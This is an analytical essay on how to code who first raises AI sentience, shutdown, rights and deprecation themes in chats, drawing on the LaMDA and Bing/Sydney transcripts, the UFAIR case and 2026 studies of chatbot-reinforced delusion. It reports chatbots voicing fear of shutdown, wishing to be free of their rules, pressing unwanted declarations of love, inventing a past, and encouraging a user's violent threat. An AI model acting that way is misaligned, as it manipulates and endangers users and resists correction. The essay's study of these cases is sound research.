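If hints don't count, the user was the first to mention any of the four themes, by asking about a replacement in turn 3. The user was also the first to raise sentience, with a question that presupposed fear. The chatbot was the first to raise shutdown and rescue. The user escalated once, in turn 5, and the chatbot once, in turn 8.

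If hints count, the first mention moves to turn 2, and the chatbot is coded as raising the topic first. Turn 3 changes from "unprompted" to "extended" because the user is now following up the chatbot's remark. A critic and a campaigner could each choose the rule that gives the result they want to publish.

Each rule can be defended. The user would probably not have asked about a replacement if the chatbot had kept talking about peas. But "I may not be around for the harvest" could be a plain warning that a chat in February won't last until July, and it only looks like a reference to retirement because of what the user asked next. Under either rule, the chatbot proposed the petition after the user had returned to the topic of gardening.

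### Checking that annotators agree

Other people should be able to apply the scheme and get similar results. The usual test is Cohen's kappa, the two-annotator version of the agreement score that Chu-Carroll and Brown used. Suppose annotators A and B separately decide whether each of 200 turns contains the rescue theme.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A: no | 5 | 188 | 193 |
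| Total | 9 | 191 | 200 |

They agree on 4 + 188 = 192 turns, so the observed agreement is 0.96. Annotator A said yes to 3.5% of the turns and B to 4.5%. If both had handed out their labels at random at those rates, they would both have said yes 0.035 × 0.045 = 0.002 of the time and both said no 0.965 × 0.955 = 0.922 of the time, rounded to three places. The chance agreement is therefore about 0.923, and

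kappa = (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.48

Kappa is lower because the label is rare, as it was in the freight dialogues. If the theme had been common, with 96 shared yeses, 96 shared noes and the same eight disagreements, kappa would have been 0.92. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, kappa was exactly zero on some tasks because one annotator used the same label throughout.

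Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) sets out the case against kappa. Two skilled annotators may both answer no for nearly every item because no is the correct answer, but kappa counts most of that agreement as chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) also quotes the opposing view, that high reliability is hard to achieve when almost all the cases are alike.

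The low kappa for first mentions is a useful warning. A and B said yes 16 times in total, but only 8 of those yeses (4 from each) were on turns where they agreed. Their agreement is therefore 50% on positive cases, compared with 98% on negative ones. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is less affected by rare labels, would be 0.96, as would the B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) recommend in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Both are high because the annotators agreed on the many turns that clearly contained no first mention. It is better to publish kappa with the agreement on positive cases and the share of conversations in which both annotators picked the same speaker for the first mention.

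Coders can reach good agreement with enough training. In the study of police interviews, they practised until they agreed 90% of the time, then separately coded 40 transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.89 for the interviewers' questions. *Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback* (2023) used similar question codes on 120 conversations between people and a chatbot that played a child, and reported a kappa of 0.70.

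### Using a language model as the annotator

Moore and colleagues used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to code 391,562 messages. They gave it each message with a description of the code and some examples, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. For most codes, they counted the code as present if the score was 7 or more.

The researchers then checked the model's coding against human judgment. For each of the 28 codes, they took ten messages the model had marked yes and ten chosen at random, and three of the researchers judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model matched the human majority 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, nearly as high as the researchers' agreement with one another (0.61).

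Most of the errors, however, were false alarms. Among the 280 random messages, the model found 19 of the 25 that the human majority had marked yes, but it also flagged 30 of the 255 that they had marked no. A researcher who wants a rough total can correct for false alarms, but in a search for the first mention, a single false alarm near the start of a conversation would be mistaken for it. If the first ten turns of a conversation were free of the theme, a model with this false-alarm rate would have about a 71% chance of flagging at least one of them, assuming independent errors. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human annotation. A person should therefore check the flags in order until one proves correct.

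The model's sentience flags may also be wrong more often for users' messages than for chatbots'. The majority of human annotators agreed with the model in 13 of the 14 cases where it flagged a chatbot's message as a claim of sentience, but in only 7 of the 12 where it flagged a user's message. The annotators also agreed with each other less on users' messages, with a kappa of 0.34 compared with 0.79 for chatbots'. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in the same direction for delusional statements in largely the same logs. The size of the difference is very uncertain because each sentience code had only 20 test messages. If the difference is real, using the model's flags unchecked will attribute too many first mentions to users.

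Running several models can help find the turns that are hard to code. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders and with experts. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed with one another, and 60% of the time where the models disagreed. A team with limited time could have people review the turns where the models disagree, as well as the earliest flagged turns.

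How much text an annotator sees matters as much as how accurate the annotator is. Moore and colleagues showed their model each message with only the three before it, and Mehta and colleagues did the same. That is often enough to tell whether a message contains a theme, but not who raised it first. Suppose a user mentions in turn 4 that the chatbot will be retired in March, the conversation moves on to gardening, and in turn 60 the chatbot writes that it is dreading March. An annotator who sees only turns 57 to 60 will code the dread as unprompted and may take it for the first mention. The longest conversation in the study had 5,067 messages, so a first mention could be thousands of messages earlier.

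The human check would not catch this mistake, because the researchers saw the same three earlier messages as the model. To test for it, some human annotators have to read whole conversations from the beginning. The model can work in two passes. It first marks the themes in every turn, then codes how each one arose using a list of all the earlier marked turns, so that when it codes turn 60, the list still includes the user's remark in turn 4.

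## Who raised what in three published cases?

Two of the three cases are famous conversations short enough for one person to code in full. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published an interview with LaMDA, a language model the company was testing. In February 2023 the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose published his chat with Microsoft's Bing. The third case, the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR), is harder to code because it grew out of private chats that the public knows mostly from later descriptions.

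### LaMDA's fear of being turned off

Lemoine wrote *Is LaMDA Sentient?* with a colleague for other Google staff. It opens with LaMDA agreeing to take part in a project about itself. Lemoine then tells LaMDA he assumes "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient" and asks whether that is true. LaMDA answers, "Absolutely. I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person."

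Lemoine was the first to call LaMDA sentient, at least in this record. His turn is an unprompted claim, which is level 2 on the scale. LaMDA's reply is led, but it introduces the idea of being a person, whereas Lemoine had asked about sentience.

Shutdown came up differently, well into a series of questions about emotions. Lemoine asks, "What sorts of things are you afraid of?" and LaMDA answers that it has "a very deep fear of being turned off". The question assumes that LaMDA has fears but doesn't mention shutdown, so the claim to feel fear is led and the mention of shutdown is invited. Lemoine then asks whether that would be something like death, and LaMDA replies that it would be exactly like death. Quoting only LaMDA's answers would make it seem that LaMDA had raised both the fear and the comparison to death unprompted.

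The theme of rights arose when Lemoine asked whether LaMDA would mind if researchers tried to read its feelings from its neural network. LaMDA replied that it had no objection unless they did it to learn about humans, which would feel like being used. Lemoine compared this to Kant's principle of treating others as ends and not only as means, and LaMDA replied, "Pretty much. Don't use or manipulate me." A few turns later, Lemoine explained that the interview was meant to convince more engineers that LaMDA was a person. LaMDA asked for a promise, and he promised to do everything he could to make sure others treated it well.

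| Theme | First mention in the record | How it arose | Later escalation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Lemoine assumes that LaMDA is sentient | Unprompted | None above level 2 | Lemoine's earlier chats with LaMDA |
| Shutdown | LaMDA reports a fear of being turned off | Invited | None above level 2, though Lemoine adds the comparison with death | The original order of the questions |
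| Rights | LaMDA objects to being used | Invited (yes/no) | LaMDA: "Don't use or manipulate me" (level 3) | The original order of the questions |
| Deprecation | None | | | |

A fair coder could dispute some of these entries. "Invited" fits the question about fear better than "leading" because LaMDA was free to name anything, though someone might call the question leading because machines in fiction often fear being switched off. The escalation is more doubtful. "Don't use or manipulate me" asks people to refrain from something, and a stricter coder might not count that as a request for action. That coder would attribute the escalation to Lemoine, who told LaMDA that "we can teach them together" to see it as a person. One could even place his escalation in the opening lines, where he presented the interview as a way of telling Google staff about LaMDA's sentience.

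The editing is a bigger problem than any of these codes. In a note at the end, Lemoine explains that the interview combines four conversations he had on 28 March 2022 with five that his colleague had on 30 March. They sometimes changed the order of the questions and answers. They also rewrote some of their own prompts and marked each one "edited". They kept LaMDA's wording, but when it had answered prompts such as "continue", they sometimes merged the answers into a single reply.

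Lemoine's assumption about sentience is marked "edited", so the original could have been more or less leading than the published sentence. His question about fear is not marked. The joins between sessions also hide gaps in time. The colleague's question about the nature of LaMDA's consciousness appears as a follow-up to LaMDA calling itself a person, but going by the dates in the note, the colleague asked it two days later. The introduction to the public version, also called *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), mentions the separate sessions and the edited prompts but not the reordering. The internal version linked to the raw transcripts, and a coder with those transcripts could settle most of these questions.

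Lemoine says LaMDA expressed its wish for recognition "sometimes prompted and sometimes not". In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2022), he described asking LaMDA about religion until "one day it told me it had a soul". If that happened before the published interview with LaMDA, his opening assumption there may have referred to something LaMDA had already raised, and the first mention is in a chat that the document doesn't include.

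Google disagreed, and Curtis and Savulescu, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, quote a spokeswoman who said that LaMDA "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions". This is a good explanation of why LaMDA agreed that it was sentient, but a weaker one of its remark about being turned off, because LaMDA mentioned shutdown first in the published order.

By June 2022 Lemoine had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, and Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality. Metz (2022) reports in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* that Google later fired him. On the three-level scale, Lemoine's promise has no more weight than LaMDA's request.

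### Bing's wish to be alive

Roose was not a believer when he began the chat. He told The Ringer (2023) that he started it after seeing screenshots from people who were testing the limits of what Bing would write. The transcript that accompanies his *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) is complete, with only a few annotations with links added, so it is a much better record than the LaMDA interview. Each of his messages got one reply, so the exchanges are easy to number.

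In exchange 7, Roose asks whether Bing wishes it could change any of its rules, and Bing replies that it doesn't. In exchange 8 he asks what it would like to be able to do that it can't do now, and it chooses seeing images. He then asks about anxiety and stress. In exchange 15 he describes the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people repress, and asks what Bing's is like. Bing first answers that it is "just a chat mode" and doesn't think it has human emotions. Then it speculates that it may have a shadow self, one that wants to see images and change its rules.

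Roose repeats both wishes in exchange 16 and asks Bing to "be as unfiltered as possible". Bing agrees, warning that "this is not the real me", and lists many desires, including "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive".

Roose and Bing both contributed to the wish to change the rules. Roose suggested it, and Bing denied it but later offered it as a possibility. Roose repeated it, and Bing then stated it as a desire. Bing added the words "free" and "alive". A critic in Pirate Wires blames Roose for pressing on after Bing had called itself "just a chat mode". Roose did press, but the critic's quotation ends there and omits the next paragraph, in which Bing began to imagine a shadow self before Roose had asked again.

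| Theme | First mention in the record | How it arose | Later escalation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Roose, exchange 6: "How do you feel about your rules?" | Unprompted | None above level 2, even "I want to be alive" | Bing's instructions and web searches |
| Rights | Bing, exchange 12: harmful requests make it feel "not respected" | Led (Roose asked what stresses it) | Bing, exchange 27: "Please respect my boundaries" (level 3) | Three replies that a safety filter deleted |
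| Shutdown, deprecation | None | | | |
| Love (outside the four themes) | Bing, exchange 44 | Disputed | Bing insists that Roose loves it too | Any suggested replies that Bing showed Roose |

The scale works poorly here because it puts both "How do you feel about your rules?" and "I want to be alive" at level 2, although most readers would find the second far stronger. The question reaches that level because it presupposes that the chatbot has feelings.

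The first mention of sentience is also disputable, because people often ask how someone feels about something when they only want an opinion. A coder who treats exchange 6 as small talk would probably move the first mention to exchange 9, where Bing picks the Northern Lights as the image it would most like to see and adds, "I wonder how they would make me feel."

On a strict reading, the rule for role-play could exclude Bing's famous line, "I want to be alive", because it was part of an exercise that Roose requested. Bing had presented its wishes as what a shadow self would feel if it had one. On this reading, Roose was also the first to treat the exercise as sincere, when he praised Bing in exchange 17 for being "honest and vulnerable" about its feelings and asked in exchange 18 about "your desire to be a human".

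### Bing's declaration of love

Bing declared its love for Roose 28 exchanges after it wrote that it wanted to be alive. Roose wrote in his column that the declaration came "out of nowhere". In *How a chatbot charmed me* (Gaitskill, 2023), the novelist Mary Gaitskill told Bing that she also saw nothing in the conversation to trigger it. Before the declaration, Roose had used the word "love" only to say that he would love to see the Northern Lights someday.

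Roose had done a good deal to create intimacy, though. In exchange 30 he asked Bing whether they could be friends. Later he took its side against engineers who, according to Bing, would not tell it their real names. Bing was the first to complain of a lack of love, writing in exchange 37 that its makers "don't love me enough". When Bing ended a reply by asking whether Roose trusted and liked it, he answered, "i trust you and i like you!" Bing then offered him a question, a secret or a hug, and he chose a secret, "something you've never told anyone". Two replies later Bing said that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

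Bing proposed a confession and Roose accepted, so the confession was invited, but Bing supplied its content. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reprints the hidden instructions that Microsoft gave Bing, which include an order not to reveal the name Sydney but don't mention love. The name was therefore an obvious answer to a request for a secret, even though Roose had guessed it in exchange 3.

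McGregor compares the chatbot to an improvising actor who accepts a partner's premise and builds on it. He argues that every reply from early in the chat onwards follows from the hidden rules, earlier messages or the way people write online. His account of how Bing worked is sensible, but it doesn't help much in deciding who introduced love, because "the way people write online" could explain almost any reply.

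What happened next is less open to dispute. Roose asked four times to change the subject, and each time Bing returned to love in its reply. It stopped only when he asked for help buying a rake. A coder would have to mark Bing's last declaration of love that night as invited, because Bing had just asked whether Roose wanted to talk about something else and he had replied, "no, but i get the feeling you do." Roose's column instead presents that declaration as proof that Bing still would not drop the subject.

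Roose concedes that he pushed Bing "out of its comfort zone" and that his questions about dark fantasies may have made strange replies more likely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the chat's length and range may have contributed, but that he didn't know why Bing had declared its love.

### Who proposed the United Foundation of AI Rights?

Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman and rancher, says he founded UFAIR with Maya, a persona he talked to on ChatGPT. Libero's *Anche le IA meritano diritti?*, an Italian account of his Guardian interview, begins with ChatGPT laughing at a sarcastic joke and then apologising. Samadi felt that something more than text prediction was going on.

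Tegmark (2026), in *इन्सान और मशीन के बीच धुंधली होती लकीर*, a Hindi summary of the Guardian's reporting, dates this to late 2024 and reports that Samadi began experimenting with chatbots, one of which chose the name Maya. One day it asked whether he or anyone else would remember it after he closed the chat.

That question is the earliest reported turn that bears on any of the four themes, and it is at most a hint. Closing a chat is not the same as shutting down a model, so another coder might treat the question as a near miss about memory. Neither account includes what Samadi typed just before it. He might have been discussing something unrelated, or he might have asked Maya whether it was afraid of being forgotten.

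Accounts of the foundation itself differ in emphasis:

- Al-Sibai, in *New Group Claims AI May Be Aware and Suffering*, reports that the group formed "at the behest of the AIs", citing what its members told the Guardian.
- Crouse (2025), in *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*, writes that Samadi founded it in December and that the idea stemmed from his chats with ChatGPT.
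- Inside Telecom's *When AI Speaks Back and Demands Rights* has Samadi and Maya starting it together.

These versions could all be true. An idea can come from someone's chats with a chatbot no matter which of them said it first, and a person can found an organisation that somebody else suggested. Al-Sibai and Crouse both relied on the Guardian, so their reports are not independent evidence. They still differ on how many AIs were in the leadership, with Al-Sibai reporting seven and Crouse nine. Neither quotes the message that proposed the foundation.

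| Theme | First mention in the record | How it arose | Later escalation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Possible hint: Maya asks whether Samadi will remember it | Unknown | Maya gives protection from "deletion" as one of UFAIR's aims | What Samadi typed before the question |
| Sentience | Origin undetermined | Unknown | Maya says UFAIR "stands watch" in case an AI is conscious | The early chats |
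| Rights | Origin undetermined | Unknown | Samadi sets up UFAIR | The message that proposed it |
| Deprecation | Origin undetermined | Unknown | UFAIR opposes the retirement of GPT-4o | Any chat about the retirement |

Samadi denies that Maya's statements were hallucinations, the usual term for things a model makes up. Tegmark reports Samadi's argument that nobody calls an artificial heart fake if it pumps blood, so people should not dismiss an artificial mind that says it thinks and feels. Samadi also ran other models on his own server, without the companies' restrictions, and some of them expressed sadness or a wish to be remembered.

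These later chats could show that models other than Maya make such remarks, if Samadi's questions didn't suggest them. They can't show who proposed UFAIR. One model also reported being hungry, which is a reason to be careful with the other remarks.

### Asking the chatbot afterwards

The founding chats are unavailable, but the Guardian did ask Maya "when and how you prompted" Samadi. That wording presupposes that Maya did the prompting. An annotator would therefore code any answer as led, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users is especially likely to accept the premise. If a reporter had asked when and how Samadi prompted Maya, Maya might have given an equally confident account of that.

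A neutral question, such as "Who first suggested the foundation?", would be better but still not good, because the model behind Maya has only the text that the software supplies. That text may include saved notes or things that Samadi told it later. If it does not include the founding chats, the model can still produce a plausible account, and an account that credits Maya with the idea would sound more plausible because of Maya's role as a co-founder.

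Both published transcripts contain invented pasts. Lemoine tells LaMDA that it often claims to have done things he knows it didn't do, such as being in a classroom, and LaMDA replies that it is trying to empathise. LaMDA also introduced its fear of being turned off with the words "I've never said this out loud before", though it could not have known whether that was true.

When Roose asked Bing about the people who had built it, it described friendly chats with Alice, Bob and Carol, names that computer scientists use for imaginary people in examples. It said Alice had shown it a picture of a cake she had ruined by using salt instead of sugar, although in exchange 8 it had said it couldn't see images. When Roose couldn't find the three on the companies' websites, Bing said they used false names for security.

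Gaitskill's conversation with Bing is a closer parallel to the Guardian's interview, because she asked it to explain what it had written to Roose. It replied that it didn't know why Sydney had declared its love, but suggested that Sydney might have been trying to manipulate Roose, might have been confused by his questions, or might have made a random error. Anyone who had read the transcript could have made these guesses. Bing also told her that Roose had not been trying to be pushy, although in the original conversation it had told him he was "pushy and manipulative".

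Models can misdescribe their own part in a conversation even when they have the full text. Crouse notes that they often fail to report their own reasoning accurately. This applies equally to denials. Psychiatric Times' *Do Chatbots Have Rights?* says that companies train chatbots to deny being conscious and have commercial reasons to do so. If Maya had told the Guardian that UFAIR was entirely Samadi's idea, that would have been no more reliable than a claim that Maya had started it.

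Samadi's memory may be faulty too, but unlike the model he can remember the chats, and he may still have copies of them. A dated export from late 2024 would be far better evidence than another interview with either founder. A chatbot could help search the export if it quoted the message that first proposed the foundation and a person then looked that message up in the export.

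## Which turns escalate the conversation?

Lemoine, Roose and Samadi made the news because their conversations were unusual, so their cases can't show which turns usually escalate a theme. Finding that out requires a large set of conversations with the messages in order. Two studies from 2026 use one such set, the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. Moore and colleagues counted how often one kind of message followed another. Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model of how the user and the chatbot influence each other.

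In that model, a user's message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect fades within a few turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest influence over a whole conversation. Neither team counted who raised a theme first. Both measured how often themes recur, which isn't quite the same as escalation.

### What the logs contain

The 391,562 messages come from 4,761 conversations, and a few heavy users account for most of them. One person's log has 121,415 messages, nearly a third. The two largest logs together hold almost half the messages, while the smallest has only 125. Where the model is known, it is GPT-4o about 81% of the time, so the results may not apply to other chatbots.

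Moore and colleagues sorted their 28 codes into five groups: flattery and agreement, delusional content, relationships, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. A language model applied the codes and had to quote the words that justified each score. Its agreement with human annotators was only moderate.

By this count, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users described the chatbot as sentient in 20.6% of theirs. Each figure is the average of 19 rates, one per user, so the log with 125 messages counts as much as the one with 121,415. The annotator flagged 50,613 chatbot messages in all, which would be about 26% of the chatbots' output if they wrote half of the messages. The similar averages don't show which side made such statements first.

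None of the codes covers shutdown or deprecation, although Moore and colleagues report that users often worried that someone would erase their "unique" and "conscious" chatbots. One user promised to stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Another believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

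On the three-level scale, his threat already counts as action, so the chatbot's reply would not register as an escalation, even though it proposed a rescue and encouraged the violence. The published excerpt leaves out the earlier turns, which might show who first suggested that the company had killed her.

### After a user treats the chatbot as a person

Moore and colleagues also looked at the three messages after each coded message. They estimated that the chatbot claimed sentience at 3.9 times the baseline after a user expressed romantic interest, and at 2.3 times the baseline after a user treated it as a person. Their project page describes the chatbot as 3.9 times "more likely" to claim sentience, which most readers will take to mean that the probability itself rose by that much.

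The chance of a chatbot claiming sentience within three messages can't have risen 3.9-fold, because the baseline is too high. Messages in which a chatbot claims sentience make up 12.9% of all messages by both speakers. If they occurred independently, the chance of at least one in any three messages would be 1 − 0.871³, or about 34%, and 3.9 times that is 133%, which is impossible for a probability.

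The multipliers are odds ratios, according to a caption in the paper. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 34% chance means odds of 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52. Multiplying those odds by 3.9 gives 2.0, a 67% chance, and multiplying them by 2.3 gives 1.2, a 54% chance. On these estimates, the chance of a sentience claim roughly doubled after romantic interest and rose by about 60% after a user treated the chatbot as a person. If the baseline counted only the chatbots' messages, it would be higher and the relative increases would be smaller.

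Real claims come in clusters, so the true chance of finding one in a random run of three messages is lower than the formula gives. Moore and colleagues point out that this should, if anything, make their multipliers too small. But they also pooled the messages of all 19 users, which could make the multipliers too large.

Suppose one user treats the chatbot as a person in half of their messages, and another does so in only 2%. Whatever a message says, the chatbot claims sentience within the next three messages 60% of the time with the first user and 10% of the time with the second. If each user writes 1,000 messages, a claim follows 302 of the 520 messages that treat the chatbot as a person, or 58%, compared with 35% of all 2,000 messages. The odds ratio between these two rates is about 2.6, higher than the 2.3 in the real logs, even though neither user's remarks have any effect.

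The association may still be real. Calculating the ratio separately for each user would help show how much of it comes from differences between users.

The code for treating the chatbot as a person also covers questions such as "Do you feel angry?", so if the chatbot replies "Yes, a little", the pair counts towards the 2.3. An annotator using the codes for how a theme arose would mark that reply as invited. If a user says "you deserve better" and the chatbot responds by describing its fear of deletion, that pair counts in the same way, even though the chatbot has done something quite different.

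### From the chatbot to the user

These multipliers describe how chatbots respond to users. Campaigners and their critics disagree more about the reverse, where a chatbot claims to be sentient and the user comes to believe it. A heat map in the paper's appendix covers every pair of codes, including this one, but it shows the strength of each link only as a shade of colour, and Moore and colleagues don't discuss this pair.

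They report that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either speaker, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. These differences don't show that such messages cause people to keep talking.

The calculation can't support that conclusion, because it compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A message halfway through a 40-message chat has 20 messages after it, and one halfway through a 400-message chat has 200. Once the position is fixed, the number of remaining messages depends only on the total length, so the result shows that claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. The claims may lengthen conversations, or long conversations may give them more time to appear. Moore and colleagues accept that either is possible.

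### A model of two-way influence

Mehta and colleagues used almost the same set of messages (390,447) but only one kind of label, which marks whether a message endorses a delusion. They use "delusion" to mean an idea that is implausible by the standards of shared reality, not a diagnosis. Their model has four pathways of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker's earlier messages to that speaker's later ones.

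The model predicts the log-odds of a delusional message, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. With U for the user and C for the chatbot, the two equations are:

log-odds of a delusional user message = α_U + β_CU × z_CU + β_UU × z_UU

log-odds of a delusional chatbot message = α_C + β_UC × z_UC + β_CC × z_CC

The first letter in each pair is the influencing speaker, so UC is the user's influence on the chatbot. Each α sets how often a speaker produces delusional messages when nothing earlier in the conversation prompts them to. Each z is the influence built up along a pathway, and each β sets how strongly it acts. The α and β values can differ between participants.

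Every delusional message adds 1 to the influence on its pathways, and the total then shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn of the speaker under influence:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of that speaker's turns it takes for the influence to halve. Every z resets to zero when a new conversation starts.

For the three pathways that involve the chatbot, the average coefficients and half-lives give these effects for a single delusional message:

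| Pathway | β | Half-life in turns | Odds at next turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.06 | × 1.00 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.25 | × 1.10 | × 1.02 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 2.1 | × 1.7 | × 1.4 |

One delusional message from the user multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, which would raise a 20% chance to 47%. The formula shrinks the 5.68 once before it has any effect. With a half-life of 0.46 turns, only about 22% of it is left by the chatbot's next reply, and 5.68 × 0.22 is about 1.26, so the odds are multiplied by e^1.26, or about 3.5. Without that decay, the multiplier would be e^5.68, or nearly 300.

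The user's influence on the chatbot starts out stronger than the chatbot's influence on the user, but it fades faster. The two are equal after t turns, where

5.68 × 2^(−t/0.46) = 1.25 × 2^(−t/0.81)

so that

t = log₂(5.68/1.25) / (1/0.46 − 1/0.81) = 2.18/0.94 ≈ 2.3

The user's influence is stronger at the first two turns, and the chatbot's is stronger from the third. Mehta and colleagues correctly conclude that chatbots influence users for longer than users influence chatbots, but both effects are small by the third turn, when a single message from the chatbot raises the odds by 10% and one from the user raises them by 6%.

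### How the chatbot's own messages build up

The chatbot's influence on itself lasts much longer. Five replies after a delusional message, the odds of another are still nearly 40% higher. The influence of messages close together adds up, so after three delusional replies in a row it totals 0.95 + 0.72 + 0.55, or about 2.2, which makes the odds of a fourth roughly nine times what they would otherwise be.

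Mehta and colleagues calculated how much influence had accumulated at each message in the real conversations:

| Pathway | Average influence (log-odds) | Messages with odds at least 1.65 times higher | Messages with odds at least 7.39 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to itself | 1.09 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| User to themselves | 0.39 | 28.3% | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 30.3% | 0.8% |
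| User to chatbot | 0.24 | 12.5% | 3.2% |

The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest. The other three averages are too uncertain to rank because their confidence intervals overlap.

This is probably because a language model continues the text in front of it, and a speaker who has just claimed to be afraid will usually go on sounding afraid. Mehta and colleagues point out that developers normally want this consistency, since a chatbot that contradicted itself would be less useful. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after writing something harmful, as well as whether it avoids writing it.

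If continuation and rights themes behave the same way, a chatbot that has once described a fear of deletion may keep returning to it, even if the user asked about it only once. Someone who read only the middle of that conversation might assume the chatbot had raised the subject first.

The model can also understate the user's influence. Suppose a user makes a delusional claim, the chatbot endorses it, and the chatbot then repeats it for ten replies. The model attributes only the effect on the first few replies to the user and the rest to the chatbot's influence on itself, although the chain might never have begun without the user's message. The short half-life describes only the direct effect of a user's message, and the full consequences can last much longer.

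### Does the chatbot affect the user?

Some psychiatrists and psychologists doubt that chatbots make much difference to people's delusions. People with delusions have long believed that television and radio presenters were talking about them, but nobody concludes that broadcasting caused the illness. A chatbot that agrees with a delusional user may look responsible for beliefs that would have developed anyway. Contradicting the user might not have helped, since it rarely works with delusions.

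To test this, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second, one-way model in which users influence the chatbot and both speakers influence themselves, but the chatbot does not influence the user. They compared the two models with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether adding the pathway from the chatbot to the user improves the fit by more than chance would. The two-way model fitted substantially better.

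With so many messages, even a weak influence could pass a test like this, so the size of the influence is more informative. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the log-odds of a delusional user message by 0.38, which is an increase of about 46% in the odds. This effect is moderate, about as large as that of the user's own earlier messages.

The comparison relies on an idea from the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the pasts of both predict the second's future better than the second's past alone. Here, the user's and chatbot's earlier messages together predict what the user will write better than the user's earlier messages alone.

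Granger causality is weaker than ordinary causation because something else may produce both series. For example, a company might announce a model's retirement. In thousands of chats, the chatbot finds the news in a web search and mentions it, and a few minutes later the user sees it on their phone and mentions it too. The chatbot's messages would predict the users' messages well, even if no user read what the chatbot wrote.

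In the real logs, the most obvious shared cause is the subject of the conversation. Once a chat has turned to telepathy, both speakers are likely to write delusional messages until they change the subject. Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself may just mean that the subject hasn't changed. A user's declining health can also affect both sides, since someone who is sleeping badly and becoming more unwell may write stranger messages and draw stranger replies, regardless of how those replies affect them. The user's earlier messages capture some of this decline, but probably not all of it.

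The labels are another weakness. In the test on human-coded messages, 3 of the 12 chatbot messages that the annotator flagged as delusional were false alarms, as were 4 of the 12 user messages. Mehta and colleagues treat the labels as correct. Random mistakes would mostly hide real influence, but these mistakes may not be random. Because the annotator also saw the preceding messages, a strange chatbot message could lead the annotator to label an ambiguous user reply as delusional too, and the model would then count that mistake as the chatbot's influence on the user.

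An experiment could settle much of this, but researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional. Mehta and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a causal influence but don't present them as proof.

### Replaying the logs to other models

Experiments on the chatbot's side are easier. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave other models excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the same users' logs. At each user message, the new model received the original excerpt up to that point and wrote its own reply. The researchers scored the reply and then discarded it, so the next test again used the original conversation.

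In the fifty excerpts with frequent claims of sentience, the original chatbots made such claims in 81% of their replies. Given the same user messages and the same earlier claims from the original chatbot, GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, did so in 14% of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 27%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 50% and Grok 4.20 in 66%. The influence of earlier messages therefore depends a great deal on the model, and the half-lives that Mehta and colleagues estimated, mostly from GPT-4o, may not hold for its successors.

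GPT-4o itself claimed sentience in only 45% of its new replies. Moore, Mock and colleagues expected a drop, because they had picked excerpts in which the behaviour was unusually common. They add that the original chatbots may have had system prompts or memories that were missing from the replay.

Moore, Mock and colleagues found that adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour, a category that includes claims of sentience, by about 4 percentage points. The increase remained after they controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. So a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies, which Mehta and colleagues emphasise, probably doesn't fully explain the increase. The user's earlier messages and the length of the conversation may also matter.

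### Recurrence and escalation

Neither study measures escalation directly. Both use yes/no labels for each message, so a chatbot that writes "I feel sad" ten times gets the same labels as one that begins with sadness and, by its tenth message, asks the user to hire a lawyer. The model of influence shows how one delusional message makes another more likely, but the later message may be milder.

With different labels, the same model could come closer to measuring escalation. A researcher could mark each turn that reaches level 2 or 3 on the scale and estimate how much each speaker's mentions of a theme raise the chance that the other will make a claim or a demand. Mehta and colleagues say their method is general and needs only ordered labels. But these logs probably contain far fewer requests to save a chatbot than delusional messages, and it would be difficult to estimate four pathways from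 a handful of requests.

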